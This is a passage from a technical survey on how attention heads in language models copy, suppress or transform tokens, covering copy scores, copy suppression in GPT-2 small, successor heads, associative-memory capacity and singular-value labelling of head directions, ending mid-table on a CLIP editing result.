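The eigenvalues are 2 + √3 and 2 − √3, or about 3.73 and 0.27. Both are positive, so the eigenvalue score is 1, the highest possible. But attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 3.

This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, −2.37) and (1, −0.63), are only about 35 degrees apart. The first token's vector, (1, 0), equals 1.37 times the second eigenvector minus 0.37 times the first. M multiplies the subtracted part by 3.73 and the other part by only 0.27, so the subtracted part dominates. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, each diagonal entry would be a weighted average of the two positive eigenvalues, and so positive.

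A positive diagonal entry doesn't prove that a head copies the token either. Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so adding 2 to every entry of M leaves the head's effect on the probabilities unchanged. The new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (5, 7), and its first diagonal entry is now 1 instead of −1.

| Measure | M | M with 2 added to every entry |
|---|---|---|
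| Eigenvalue score | 1 | 1 |
| Trace | 4 | 8 |
| Tokens with a positive diagonal entry | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Tokens that raise their own logit most | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Only the last measure shows in both cases that attending to the first token makes that token less likely. Subtracting each column's mean before reading the diagonal would also solve the problem. Elhage and colleagues kept the eigenvalue measure because positive eigenvalues are unlikely by default and matched what they found when they inspected the weights, but they did not consider it proof of copying.

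A head can copy a whole vocabulary even though M has low rank. For a head in GPT-2 small, M has rank at most 64, while the identity matrix on 50,000 tokens has rank 50,000. But M does not have to be the identity for each token to raise its own logit more than any other. Suppose n tokens are equally spaced around a circle, and the entry for any two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. This matrix has rank 2, and every token still raises its own logit the most. Low rank makes the margin smaller. With 64 tokens on the circle, each token raises its own logit by 1 and its two neighbours' logits by 0.995.

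### The copy score and the effective embedding

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied the top-k measure to GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the correct next word is "Mary". Three heads near the end of the model, which they called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. To test whether these heads would copy any name, they took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, applied each head's W_OV, and converted the result to logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

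Two other heads, the negative name movers, lowered the logit of the correct name. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of W_OV, these heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

The score starts after the first MLP layer because the raw embedding is a poor description of the input to later heads. This is clearest in GPT-2 small, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (W_U = W_Eᵀ), making W_U W_E symmetric. If the model predicted directly from the embedding, "Barack" would raise the logit of "Obama" exactly as much as "Obama" would raise the logit of "Barack". Each token would also raise its own logit by the squared length of its embedding, although words rarely follow themselves. The model therefore has to transform the embedding before it is much use for prediction.

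McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tested how much the raw embedding matters after that. They subtracted it from the stream just after the first MLP had added its output, and the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They therefore replaced W_E with an "effective embedding", the first MLP's output for a single token with attention switched off. The expanded circuit becomes

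W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

where MLP₀ acts on each column of W_E separately. This matrix still has one column per source token, so all four measures apply to it. Wang and colleagues' version differs slightly, since the stream in a real sentence also contains what the first attention layer brought from other positions.

Models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices do not have the symmetry problem, but W_E also only partly describes what their later heads read. The effective embedding accounts for only the first layer's changes. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the source vector along the effective embedding, a layer-10 head's attention to its most important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The median drop was 0.06 when they instead used a vector that had passed through all the earlier layers, with each position attending only to itself and the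 start of the text. These tests concern the keys, but the head computes its values from the same source vector.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

That layer-10 head is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from 0), one of the two negative name movers. In the task with names, it seems to hurt the model's performance by lowering the right answer's logit. McDougall and colleagues examined it on OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data, and found a more general role that they called copy suppression. On the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

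The head's weights fit this description. When the head attends to a token, that token's own logit is among the ten it lowers most for 84.70% of the vocabulary, and among the 5% it lowers most for 98.86%. These figures assume that the source vector is the effective embedding and that the head attends to nothing else. McDougall and colleagues therefore also tested cases from real text in which more than 10% of L10H7's attention was on a single source token. That token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of these cases, so what the weights suggest largely holds in practice.

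Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "their" and "the". In the check on real text, the source token was among the ten most suppressed but was not first in 42% of cases. In 90% of those, the most suppressed token was a close variant, such as a plural or the same word with different capitalization. For example, attending to "prisons" suppressed "prison" most. The head seems to suppress a small group of related tokens.

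An OV circuit that suppresses every token it reads would be harmful if the head attended to words that should come next. The QK circuit makes this less common because it tends to direct attention to an earlier word when the model is about to repeat it. McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a position where the model already predicts that token. The keys were the effective embeddings of all tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token itself received the highest attention score.

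To find how much of the head's behavior this explains, they removed everything else. From each source's contribution they kept only the part that lowers the source token's own logit. They kept these contributions only for the 5% of source tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. They then compared the model's output probabilities with the original ones, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If D_kept is the average divergence after this operation and D_none the divergence when the head's whole direct effect is replaced by its average, the share explained is

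1 − D_kept / D_none

which came to 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only its sources gave 95.2%.

The 76.9% figure depends on several choices. The share was 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss at each token. Either restriction alone also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although L10H7 scored highest on the combined measure. A separate test recomputed the attention scores from only the part of the stream that predicts each source token, and recovered 25%. Counting related words and fitting a scale and offset for every token raised this to 61%. The evidence is therefore strong that L10H7 suppresses the tokens it attends to, but weaker on exactly when it does so.

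Suppression helps the model on average, but L10H7 worsens predictions at almost as many tokens as it improves them. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may reduce overconfidence, counter crude copying by earlier heads, or offset the tendency to repeat tokens that comes from a shared embedding matrix. The last explanation cannot cover every case, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that best fit the attention pattern were among the three most negative heads on the task with names.

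Copy suppression also makes it harder to judge the importance of heads that copy. If a name mover stops writing a name, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they suppress less, which partly makes up for the loss. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of this compensation. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for reproducing interpretability experiments, repeated the work on GPT-2 small. The same three name movers and two negative heads had the strongest effects when their outputs were replaced one at a time. But replacing all three name movers' outputs with their averages changed the gap between the two names' logits only from 3.484 to 3.520. A high copy score therefore does not show that the model's performance depends on the head.

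Negative eigenvalues may also let a head delete information. Elhage and colleagues suggested this for heads that attend mostly to their own position and have large negative eigenvalues in W_OV. If such a head gives its own position attention a and reads a direction with eigenvalue λ, adding its output multiplies the stream's component along that direction by 1 + aλ (ignoring normalisation). With a = 1 and λ = −1, the component becomes zero. This would free space in the stream for later layers even if the direction had no direct effect on the logits.

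### Copying a property, or copying in other coordinates

In models slightly larger than their toy ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. Suppose a head copies only number, and an entry of its M is 1 if the two words are both singular or both plural, and −1 otherwise. With n words, this matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, n, so its eigenvalue score is 1, and all its diagonal entries are positive. But attending to "dogs" raises the logits of "they" and "are" as much as that of "dogs". With thousands of plural words in the vocabulary, a top-five score could easily be close to zero, so the eigenvalue score is the better measure of this kind of copying.

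Looking at W_OV alone can mislead in a different way. Suppose two tokens have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and unembedding rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). A head whose W_OV swaps the two coordinates has zeros on its diagonal and eigenvalues of 1 and −1. Yet when the head attends to the first token, it writes (0, 1), which raises that token's logit by 1. Attending to the second token likewise raises the second token's logit by 1, so the expanded matrix W_U W_OV W_E is the identity. If W_OV were the identity instead, attending to either token would raise the other token's logit.

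Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, studied a three-layer model that predicts sequences in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant vector. Almost all the heads in the first layer attend to the previous vector, but their value-output matrices look nothing like the identity. When Bhargav and Gu plotted the coordinates of the value-output circuits' inputs against those of their outputs, the points lay close to a line with a slope between 2.1 and 2.5 and an R² of 0.83. The R² averaged only 0.598 for random input vectors, so copying was more accurate for the vectors the model actually uses.

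Their explanation is that the heads copy within the embedding's subspace and write other information outside it. They found that 84.15% of the write's length was outside. This figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. If the source vector lay entirely in the embedding's subspace, a write with that much of its length outside could match the source with an R² of only about 0.29. The source vectors must therefore also have large components outside the subspace, perhaps from position information, and the heads seem to copy those too.

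The last layer's matrices resemble a negative identity. Bhargav and Gu think the first layer overshoots the next vector and the last layer subtracts the excess, which would be a numerical counterpart to copy suppression.

### Copying whole words

Tokenisers often split a word into several tokens, so copying a word can differ from copying a token. In the one-layer models studied by Elhage and colleagues, "Ralph" with a space before it is a single token, but without the space it is "R" followed by "alph". Some heads at "R" attend back to the single-token version and raise the logit of "alph". This copying does not appear on the diagonal of M because the source and output tokens differ.

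Larger models have heads that carry the meaning of a word that spans several tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for these heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a random token sequence, a name or phrase of several tokens, and then the same random sequence followed by only the first token of the phrase. A second version of each prompt had different tokens in its first half, so there was nothing useful to copy. They ran the second version but replaced one head's output, at the position just before the phrase's repeated first token, with its output from the first version. The head's concept copying score is how much this raises the probability of the phrase's second token.

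Skipping a token in this way is meant to distinguish heads that carry a whole phrase from heads that copy one token at a time. Either kind would help predict the first token of the phrase, but only a head that carries the whole phrase should also help predict the second. The model predicts the second token one position after the replaced output, so later layers must move the information there. The expanded matrix W_U W_OV W_E contains only the direct route to the logits at the head's own position, so it could not show this effect.

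For comparison, Feucht and colleagues also scored heads on copying the next token of a random sequence. These token scores did not correlate with the concept scores, and few heads ranked high on both. Heads with high token scores tended to attend to the token that should come next. These are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current context and copy what followed it. Heads with high concept scores tended to attend to the last token of a word, where earlier work had found that models collect information about the whole word.

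In Llama-2-7b, removing the top concept heads lowered accuracy on translating words and on giving synonyms and antonyms, but the model could still copy text verbatim. With the top token heads removed instead, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and prompted the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence. The separation between the two groups' effects was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and weaker when every word was a single token.

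The outputs of the concept heads also seem largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

These results come from activations, but one can also use the heads' weights as a filter. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the value-output matrices of the top 80 concept heads,

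L = Σ_h W_O^h W_V^h

and applied L to Llama-2-7b's internal vectors for single words. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, which should land nearest to Beijing. It did so for 80% of analogies with L and 47% with the unfiltered vectors. The sum of all the model's value-output matrices did worse on most tasks, so the gain depends on which heads one chooses. A sum over token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

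Each head's matrix has rank at most 128, but L, the sum of 80 of them, has the full rank of 4,096, so it removes no direction completely. Keeping only its 256 strongest directions left the accuracy intact, so the information that matters for these analogies lies in a much smaller subspace than L's full rank suggests.

### Proving that a copying head works

All the evidence so far comes from measurements on samples or from analyses of weights that make simplifying assumptions. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation based on copying can support a guaranteed lower bound on a model's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer, one head and no MLP, and its d_model and d_head are both 32.

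The QK circuit gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to. The expanded OV matrix cannot be the identity, because there are 64 tokens and the width is only 32, but it copies well by the top-k measure with k = 1. Every number above about 6 raises its own logit more than any other, and off-diagonal entries average about 22 less than the diagonal one. Copying can fail for the smallest numbers, but this matters little because only 2,401 of the 16.8 million possible lists contain nothing larger than 6.

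The simplest proof of accuracy runs the model on every list, which gives the exact value, 0.9992 on average. A shorter proof uses the split into QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path. Because the head writes a weighted average over its sources, Gross and colleagues showed that it is enough to check lists with at most three distinct numbers (the largest, the last and one other). The model is right on a given list if it is right on every such list that can be formed from it with the same largest and last numbers. Assuming the least favourable order shortens the proof further.

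| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| At most three distinct numbers | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Worst cases for each circuit separately | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| The same, with low-rank approximations of the QK circuit and the direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ |

The second proof guarantees 95% accuracy with about four million times fewer operations than the first. The bounds below it are looser because the proof must assume that the errors in its separate parts combine in the worst possible way, which they don't in the trained models.

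Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for verifying that the OV circuit copies tokens, so they had to multiply out the full expanded matrix and check its entries. In the QK circuit, one singular value is about 620 times larger than the next, so a single direction can almost replace the whole matrix. They attribute the lack of a similar shortcut for copying partly to having no account of how a low-rank matrix can copy so many tokens. The circle of tokens described earlier shows one way this is possible in principle, but nobody has shown that these models use it.

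## Heads that turn one token into another

The largest entries of a head's expanded OV circuit can also lie off the diagonal. Attending to one token then raises the logit of a different token, so a head can turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "France" into "Paris".

### Storing pairs as a sum of outer products

The outer product u eᵀ of two column vectors is a matrix of rank 1. It maps a vector x to (e · x) u, so it detects how much of e is in x and writes that much of u. A sum of such matrices can store several pairs:

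W_OV = u₁ e₁ᵀ + u₂ e₂ᵀ + …

Here e_i is the vector that the head reads for the i-th input token, and u_i is the output token's row of W_U, turned into a column. Researchers call this a linear associative memory, an idea that dates from the 1970s. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), which describes a layer of an image generator the same way, notes that storage is error-free if the input vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

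Suppose the head reads (1, 0) for "Monday" and (0, 1) for "France", and the rows of W_U are (0, 1) for "Tuesday" and (1, 0) for "Paris". The two outer products then add up to the matrix on the left:

```
Perpendicular inputs    Overlapping inputs    Corrected

     | 0  1 |             | 0.6  0.8 |        | 0   1.25 |
     | 1  0 |             | 1    0   |        | 1  -0.75 |
```

This matrix maps "Monday" to (0, 1), which gives "Tuesday" a logit of 1 and "Paris" a logit of 0. It maps "France" to (1, 0), which does the reverse.

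Now suppose the vector for "France" is (0.6, 0.8), so that its dot product with "Monday" is 0.6. The sum of the outer products becomes the middle matrix, which maps "Monday" to (0.6, 1). "Tuesday" still gets a logit of 1, but "Paris" now gets 0.6. This leakage from one pair into another is called interference. It does no harm here because "Tuesday" still has the higher logit. But suppose we add a third dimension and a third pair, "Eiffel" to "Paris", whose input vector also has a dot product of 0.6 with "Monday". Attending to "Monday" then gives "Paris" a logit of 1.2, which is higher than the logit of 1 for "Tuesday".

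The matrix on the right removes the interference between the two original pairs, mapping "Monday" to exactly (0, 1) and "France" to exactly (1, 0). It replaces each e_i in the sum with a vector perpendicular to the other input: (1, −0.75) for "Monday" and (0, 1.25) for "France". The rank limits how many pairs a head can store exactly. If the output vectors are linearly independent, n exact pairs need a matrix of rank n, so a head in GPT-2 small could hold only 64. As with copying, though, the mapping doesn't have to be exact, because the right token only needs to get the highest logit.

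### How many pairs fit

Random vectors are convenient for studying capacity because they are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (*Birth of a Transformer*, 2023) note that two random vectors with d coordinates and length about 1 typically have a dot product of around 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768. They also show that gradient descent on a matrix between fixed embeddings produces a weighted sum of outer products, plus a remnant of the starting weights. In a small two-layer model that they trained on synthetic text, the second head's output matrix learned its pairs while attention was still almost uniform, and the query and key matrices began to learn only after that.

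Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a d × d matrix can store a number of pairs proportional to d², up to logarithmic factors, if the embeddings are random and no two inputs share an output. With perpendicular embeddings it can store at most d pairs, so tolerating some interference greatly increases capacity. They also showed that a matrix of rank m can store a number of pairs proportional to m × d, again up to logarithmic factors.

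The exact limit for a full-rank matrix is now known. When n pairs share the matrix, each wrong token's logit is a sum of about n small interference terms, and its typical size is √n/d if the right token's logit is about 1. The largest of n such logits is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size. The right token wins if 1 is greater than √(2n ln n)/d, that is, if

d² > 2n ln n

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that this rough argument gives the correct threshold for large d. Below this threshold, no matrix can store all n pairs.

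A plain sum of outer products needs d² to be about 8n ln n, so it stores roughly a quarter as many pairs as the best matrix. It stores fewer because the right tokens' logits also vary. The lowest right logit falls as far below 1 as the highest wrong logit rises above 0, which doubles the required gap and quadruples d². The best matrix avoids this by raising every right logit just above the highest wrong one.

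Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated how much a rank limit reduces a matrix's storage capacity. At full rank, n ln n / d² can reach 0.50, compared with 0.46 at half the full rank and 0.31 at a quarter. To get the value for rank m, they took the best full-rank matrix and halved the fraction of its total squared singular values that lies in its m strongest directions. A moderate cut in rank therefore has a small effect because it removes only the weakest directions. They proved that a matrix of rank m can reach this value. It is still unknown whether another matrix of the same rank could exceed it, except in a simplified version of the problem where each input has its own set of competing outputs.

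For a head in GPT-2 small, with rank 64 and width 768, the formula gives about 0.13, or roughly 8,700 pairs. Full rank would give 28,700, so a head with a twelfth of the rank has almost a third of the capacity. These numbers are only a guide, because the formula is exact only for very large d, trained embeddings are not random, and the networks that Giorlandino and colleagues trained stored more pairs than it predicts. Still, a rank of 64 clearly allows far more than 64 pairs.

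### Facts that depend on two tokens

Bietti and colleagues point out that a linear map cannot store a separate output for a combination of tokens, such as "Paris" for "France" and "capital" together, or "French" for "France" and "language". It always maps the sum of two vectors to the sum of their individual outputs.

Nichani and colleagues found a way around this for a one-layer transformer without an MLP. One head maps the subject to the sum of all its possible answers, and another does the same for the relation. If "France" adds 1 to the scores of "Paris" and "French", and "capital" adds 1 to the scores of "Paris" and "Cairo", only "Paris" scores 2. In this construction, a head can handle about d_head subjects or relations, each with up to about d_model answers.

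Nichani and colleagues also trained small transformers on invented facts. The number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total parameter count, and a model could make up for a smaller MLP with larger attention matrices. Their analysis of a simplified model, which assumes far more subjects than relations, predicts that the OV entries for relations grow first. The model then goes through a stage in which it ignores the subject, so if asked for the capital of France, it would give the capital of a random country.

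### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that map an item in an ordered sequence to the next one. They used eight sequences: the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", letters, and the days and months both in full and abbreviated. For each token, they computed its column of W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E), the expanded circuit that starts from the effective embedding. A head passes on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than every other day. A successor head is one that passes on more than half of the tokens.

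Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Their test is lenient in one way, since it ignores all tokens outside the sequence, so they also examined one of these heads, L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B, on 128 passages of ordinary text. They replaced the head's direct effect on the logits with an average and recorded where the loss rose. Predicting a successor accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit in these cases. The head also completes acronyms, for example by attending to "Defense" when the next token is "OSD".

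This successor head seems to use directions that many tokens share, rather than storing each pair separately. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on the first MLP's outputs. For each number, they found the direction whose removal most reduced the probability of the successor. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit shared that group's most common direction. Given only the direction for 3, the head raises the logits of numbers that end in 4.

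The same structure extends beyond numerals. A linear classifier trained to recover the last digit of numerals from these activations also gave the right value for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences. Subtracting the direction for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made "eighth" the head's top output among the ordinals. Edits that raised the last digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Edits that lowered it worked much less well, because the head also has a general bias toward larger numbers that the ten directions do not capture. The method failed on days and letters. The ten directions explain only part of what the head does, but they show that the input side of an outer product can be a feature shared by many tokens rather than a single token, which uses far less rank than one direction per token.

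### Scoring every head on lists of relations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this kind of search to 20 relations, including country to capital, adjective to comparative and English to French. Their method, MAPS, uses only the weights. For each relation, it takes a list of token pairs and computes the share in which the output token's entry is among the k highest in the input token's column of W_U W_OV W_E. For most relations k was 10, or 25 in Llama-3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. They count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

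They applied MAPS to six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B. To check the scores, they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded whether each head's actual output promoted "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads between the two measures was 0.85 for capitals but only about 0.5 for companies and their products. For a word's last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when heads could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when they attended normally. Some heads evidently do different things in different contexts.

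They also removed the highest-scoring heads for each relation and measured the model's accuracy on questions that require that relation. The table shows results for Pythia 12B.

| Relation | Accuracy of the intact model | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
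| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

Removing the heads for capitals causes severe damage that is specific to that task, while removing the heads for comparatives also hurts other tasks considerably. Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at a time, so these results don't show that any single head is necessary. The drops were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in both comparisons.

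A head often implements several relations. Among heads that implement any relation, 38% in GPT-2 xl and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B cover more than one of the four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). In the Llama-3.1 models, heads that share a value matrix often implement the same relation or suppress its outputs, possibly because they read from the same subspace.

### Heads that read more than tokens

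A table of token pairs describes only what a head does to single tokens, but heads may also respond to features that no token has by itself, such as a word's position or its role in an idiom. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge this limitation, and their results suggest it matters. They asked GPT-4o to describe the strongest mappings of each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. It found a pattern for 60% to 96% of the heads in middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers.

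The first-layer head in the small model of Bietti and colleagues is a clear example of such a head. It brings information about the previous token to the current position, but its value and output matrices keep their random starting weights, so it writes each token as a new vector nearly perpendicular to every embedding. Its expanded circuit would look like noise, yet the second head relies on this output to continue repeated sequences, which the model does almost perfectly.

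The effective embedding that Gould and colleagues used answers only part of the objection. Elhelo and Geva also tested their scores on words made of several tokens, whose meaning the model has to assemble from context. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting, the correlation with the heads' actual outputs was higher than the single-token result or within 0.05 of it. In the other 11, it dropped by at most 0.13. A high MAPS score therefore seems to carry over to contextual inputs. But the test cannot be used to estimate how many heads the method misses, because the relations are still lists of words.

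When a head outputs a fact, the association may be stored in the head or in earlier MLP layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that early MLP layers add many attributes of a subject to the residual stream at its last token, and that later attention heads typically extract the requested attribute. If the vector at "France" already contains "Paris", the head only needs to move it, and the association is in the MLPs. If the head instead maps the raw embedding of "France" to "Paris", the association is in the head's own weights. Geva and colleagues found that the extracting heads often had such mappings, so a model may store the same fact in both places.

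### Recalling a fact or suppressing a copy

A head can also make a model more factual without storing any facts. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-examined heads that Ortu and colleagues had called factual recall heads. The prompts state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence without its last word, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 usually repeats the falsehood and gives the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying two heads' attention to the false word by 10 raises the number of true answers to 5,274. One of these heads is L10H7, the copy suppression head.

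The increase could mean that these heads recall facts, or that they suppress the false word, making the true answer more likely. To test this, Campregher and colleagues replaced the falsehood in each prompt with the truth. If the heads recall facts, strengthening them should not make GPT-2 give the true answer less often. But it did, and when the heads were strengthened by a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in under 70% of cases. The heads suppress whatever the prompt has stated, whether it is true or false.

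Copying also inflated the original result. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject itself contains the true answer, as "Toyota Corolla" contains "Toyota". With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the rest. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, and strengthening its heads raised true answers from about 30% to 40% on prompts where the subject didn't contain the answer. The effects of its heads also varied more by subject matter. Some heads that strongly affected answers about places or languages had little effect on answers about organisations.

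This evidence undermines the name "factual recall heads" for the heads that Ortu and colleagues identified, but it does not apply to the country-to-capital heads that Elhelo and Geva found with MAPS. Removing those heads reduced accuracy from 97% to zero. Copying the answer from the prompt, or suppressing such a copy, cannot explain that drop, because a prompt such as "The capital of France is" does not contain "Paris".

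## Reading and writing directions from the singular value decomposition

With MAPS, Elhelo and Geva could find only the relations that they had thought to list. The singular value decomposition needs no list, because it takes its directions from the head's own weights. It writes the value-output matrix as

W_OV = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

with at most d_head terms. Here v_k is a read direction (not a value vector), u_k is a write direction and σ_k is a singular value. The read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. When the head gives its full attention to a source x, it writes

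W_OV x = Σ_k σ_k (v_k · x) u_k

Each term is an outer product, like the stored pairs in the previous section, and works as a channel from v_k to u_k. The channels cannot cancel one another because their write directions are perpendicular, so the length of the write is √(Σ σ_k² (v_k · x)²). *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to describe a head as a set of gated channels. A channel with a large σ_k still writes nothing if the source has no component along v_k.

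There is no need to decompose the full d_model × d_model matrix. One can factor W_O as Q_O R_O and W_Vᵀ as Q_V R_V, where Q_O and Q_V have d_head perpendicular columns of length 1, and R_O and R_V are square matrices of width d_head. Then

W_OV = Q_O (R_O R_Vᵀ) Q_Vᵀ

and only the small matrix in the middle needs an SVD. If that SVD is U′ S V′ᵀ, the singular values of W_OV are on the diagonal of S, the write directions are the columns of Q_O U′, and the read directions are the columns of Q_V V′. For the small head from the first section, R_O is √2 and R_V is √5, so the middle matrix is the single number √10, which is the singular value found there. For a head in GPT-2 small, the middle matrix is 64 × 64, and the work falls by a factor of roughly (768/64)² = 144.

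Folding the layer normalisation gains into W_V also changes the read directions. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, fold in the gains and then remove the direction (1, 1, …, 1) from everything the head reads or writes. Later layers subtract the mean of the coordinates, which removes anything written in that direction.

### Labels from the vocabulary

The simplest way to label a write direction is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix. The product W_U u_k has one entry per token, and the tokens with the largest entries serve as the label. To label a read direction, one can take its dot product with each token's embedding or effective embedding.

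Campregher and colleagues credit this technique to Millidge and Black and applied it to six heads of Pythia-6.9B. They had already measured how each head affects the choice between a true answer and a false one given in the prompt, so they could compare each head's labels with the subjects where that head matters.

| Head | Questions on which it matters | Words from its singular directions |
|---|---|---|
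| L20H18 | Places and languages | Places and languages |
| L24H5 | Places and languages, with opposite effects | English-speaking Commonwealth countries |
| L19H31 | Places and languages | Some US geography, also "aluminum", "algae" and "almond" |
| L21H7 | Organisations | Food, clothing and hobbies |
| L16H17 | Organisations | Hard to interpret, but no geography |
| L15H17 | All subjects | Mostly grammatical |

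The labels fit well for L20H18 and L24H5, but neither of the two heads that matter for organisations has labels about organisations. Choosing a label also takes judgement. Campregher and colleagues label "aluminum", "algae" and "almond" as organic and non-organic materials, but all three words also begin with "al".

It is also unclear whether these words describe what the head reads or what it writes. Campregher and colleagues write the decomposition as W_O W_V = USV and project the rows of V. In that order, the rows are read directions, but many software libraries multiply in the opposite order, in which case the rows would be write directions. The difference matters for a head that reads countries and writes capitals, because its read and write directions correspond to different words.

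### Text descriptions of directions in CLIP

The words nearest to a direction can miss its meaning if no single word expresses that meaning. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction for "a red apple", which a search for the nearest concept might label as either "apple" or "red". They studied CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into a shared space, with pictures near their descriptions. This means texts can label the directions that heads write in the model's image half.

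The method approximates each write direction as a sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a database with 1.35 million words and phrases. It adds one concept at a time, scoring each candidate by how well it matches what the chosen concepts leave unexplained, plus a constant λ times its average similarity to those concepts. Setting λ to 0 gives closer approximations but often selects unrelated concepts, while a larger λ gives more coherent lists.

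Gentile and colleagues applied this to the last four layers of a CLIP model. With 16 heads per layer and 64 directions per head, those layers have 4,096 directions. For the strongest direction of one head in the last layer, the concepts include "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". For a direction in another head, they include "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so the direction seems to represent the number two.

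Some directions remained only partly explained even with 50 concepts. But when Gentile and colleagues replaced the last layer's write directions with approximations built from concepts, the model classified images almost as accurately as before. The approximations were worse in earlier layers, possibly because those layers represent simpler visual features than ConceptNet's vocabulary covers, or because the projection into the shared space is meant for the final layer's output. Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, though it uses the average embedding of a large image dataset to line up images with texts.

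Gentile and colleagues then tested whether the labels help with editing the model. In the Waterbirds dataset, many birds appear against backgrounds that don't match their habitat, and CLIP often relies on the background. GPT-5-mini rated how strongly each direction's label related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers zeroed the singular value of every direction that scored at least 3 out of 5. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where that accuracy is lowest.

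| Edit | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random singular directions removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
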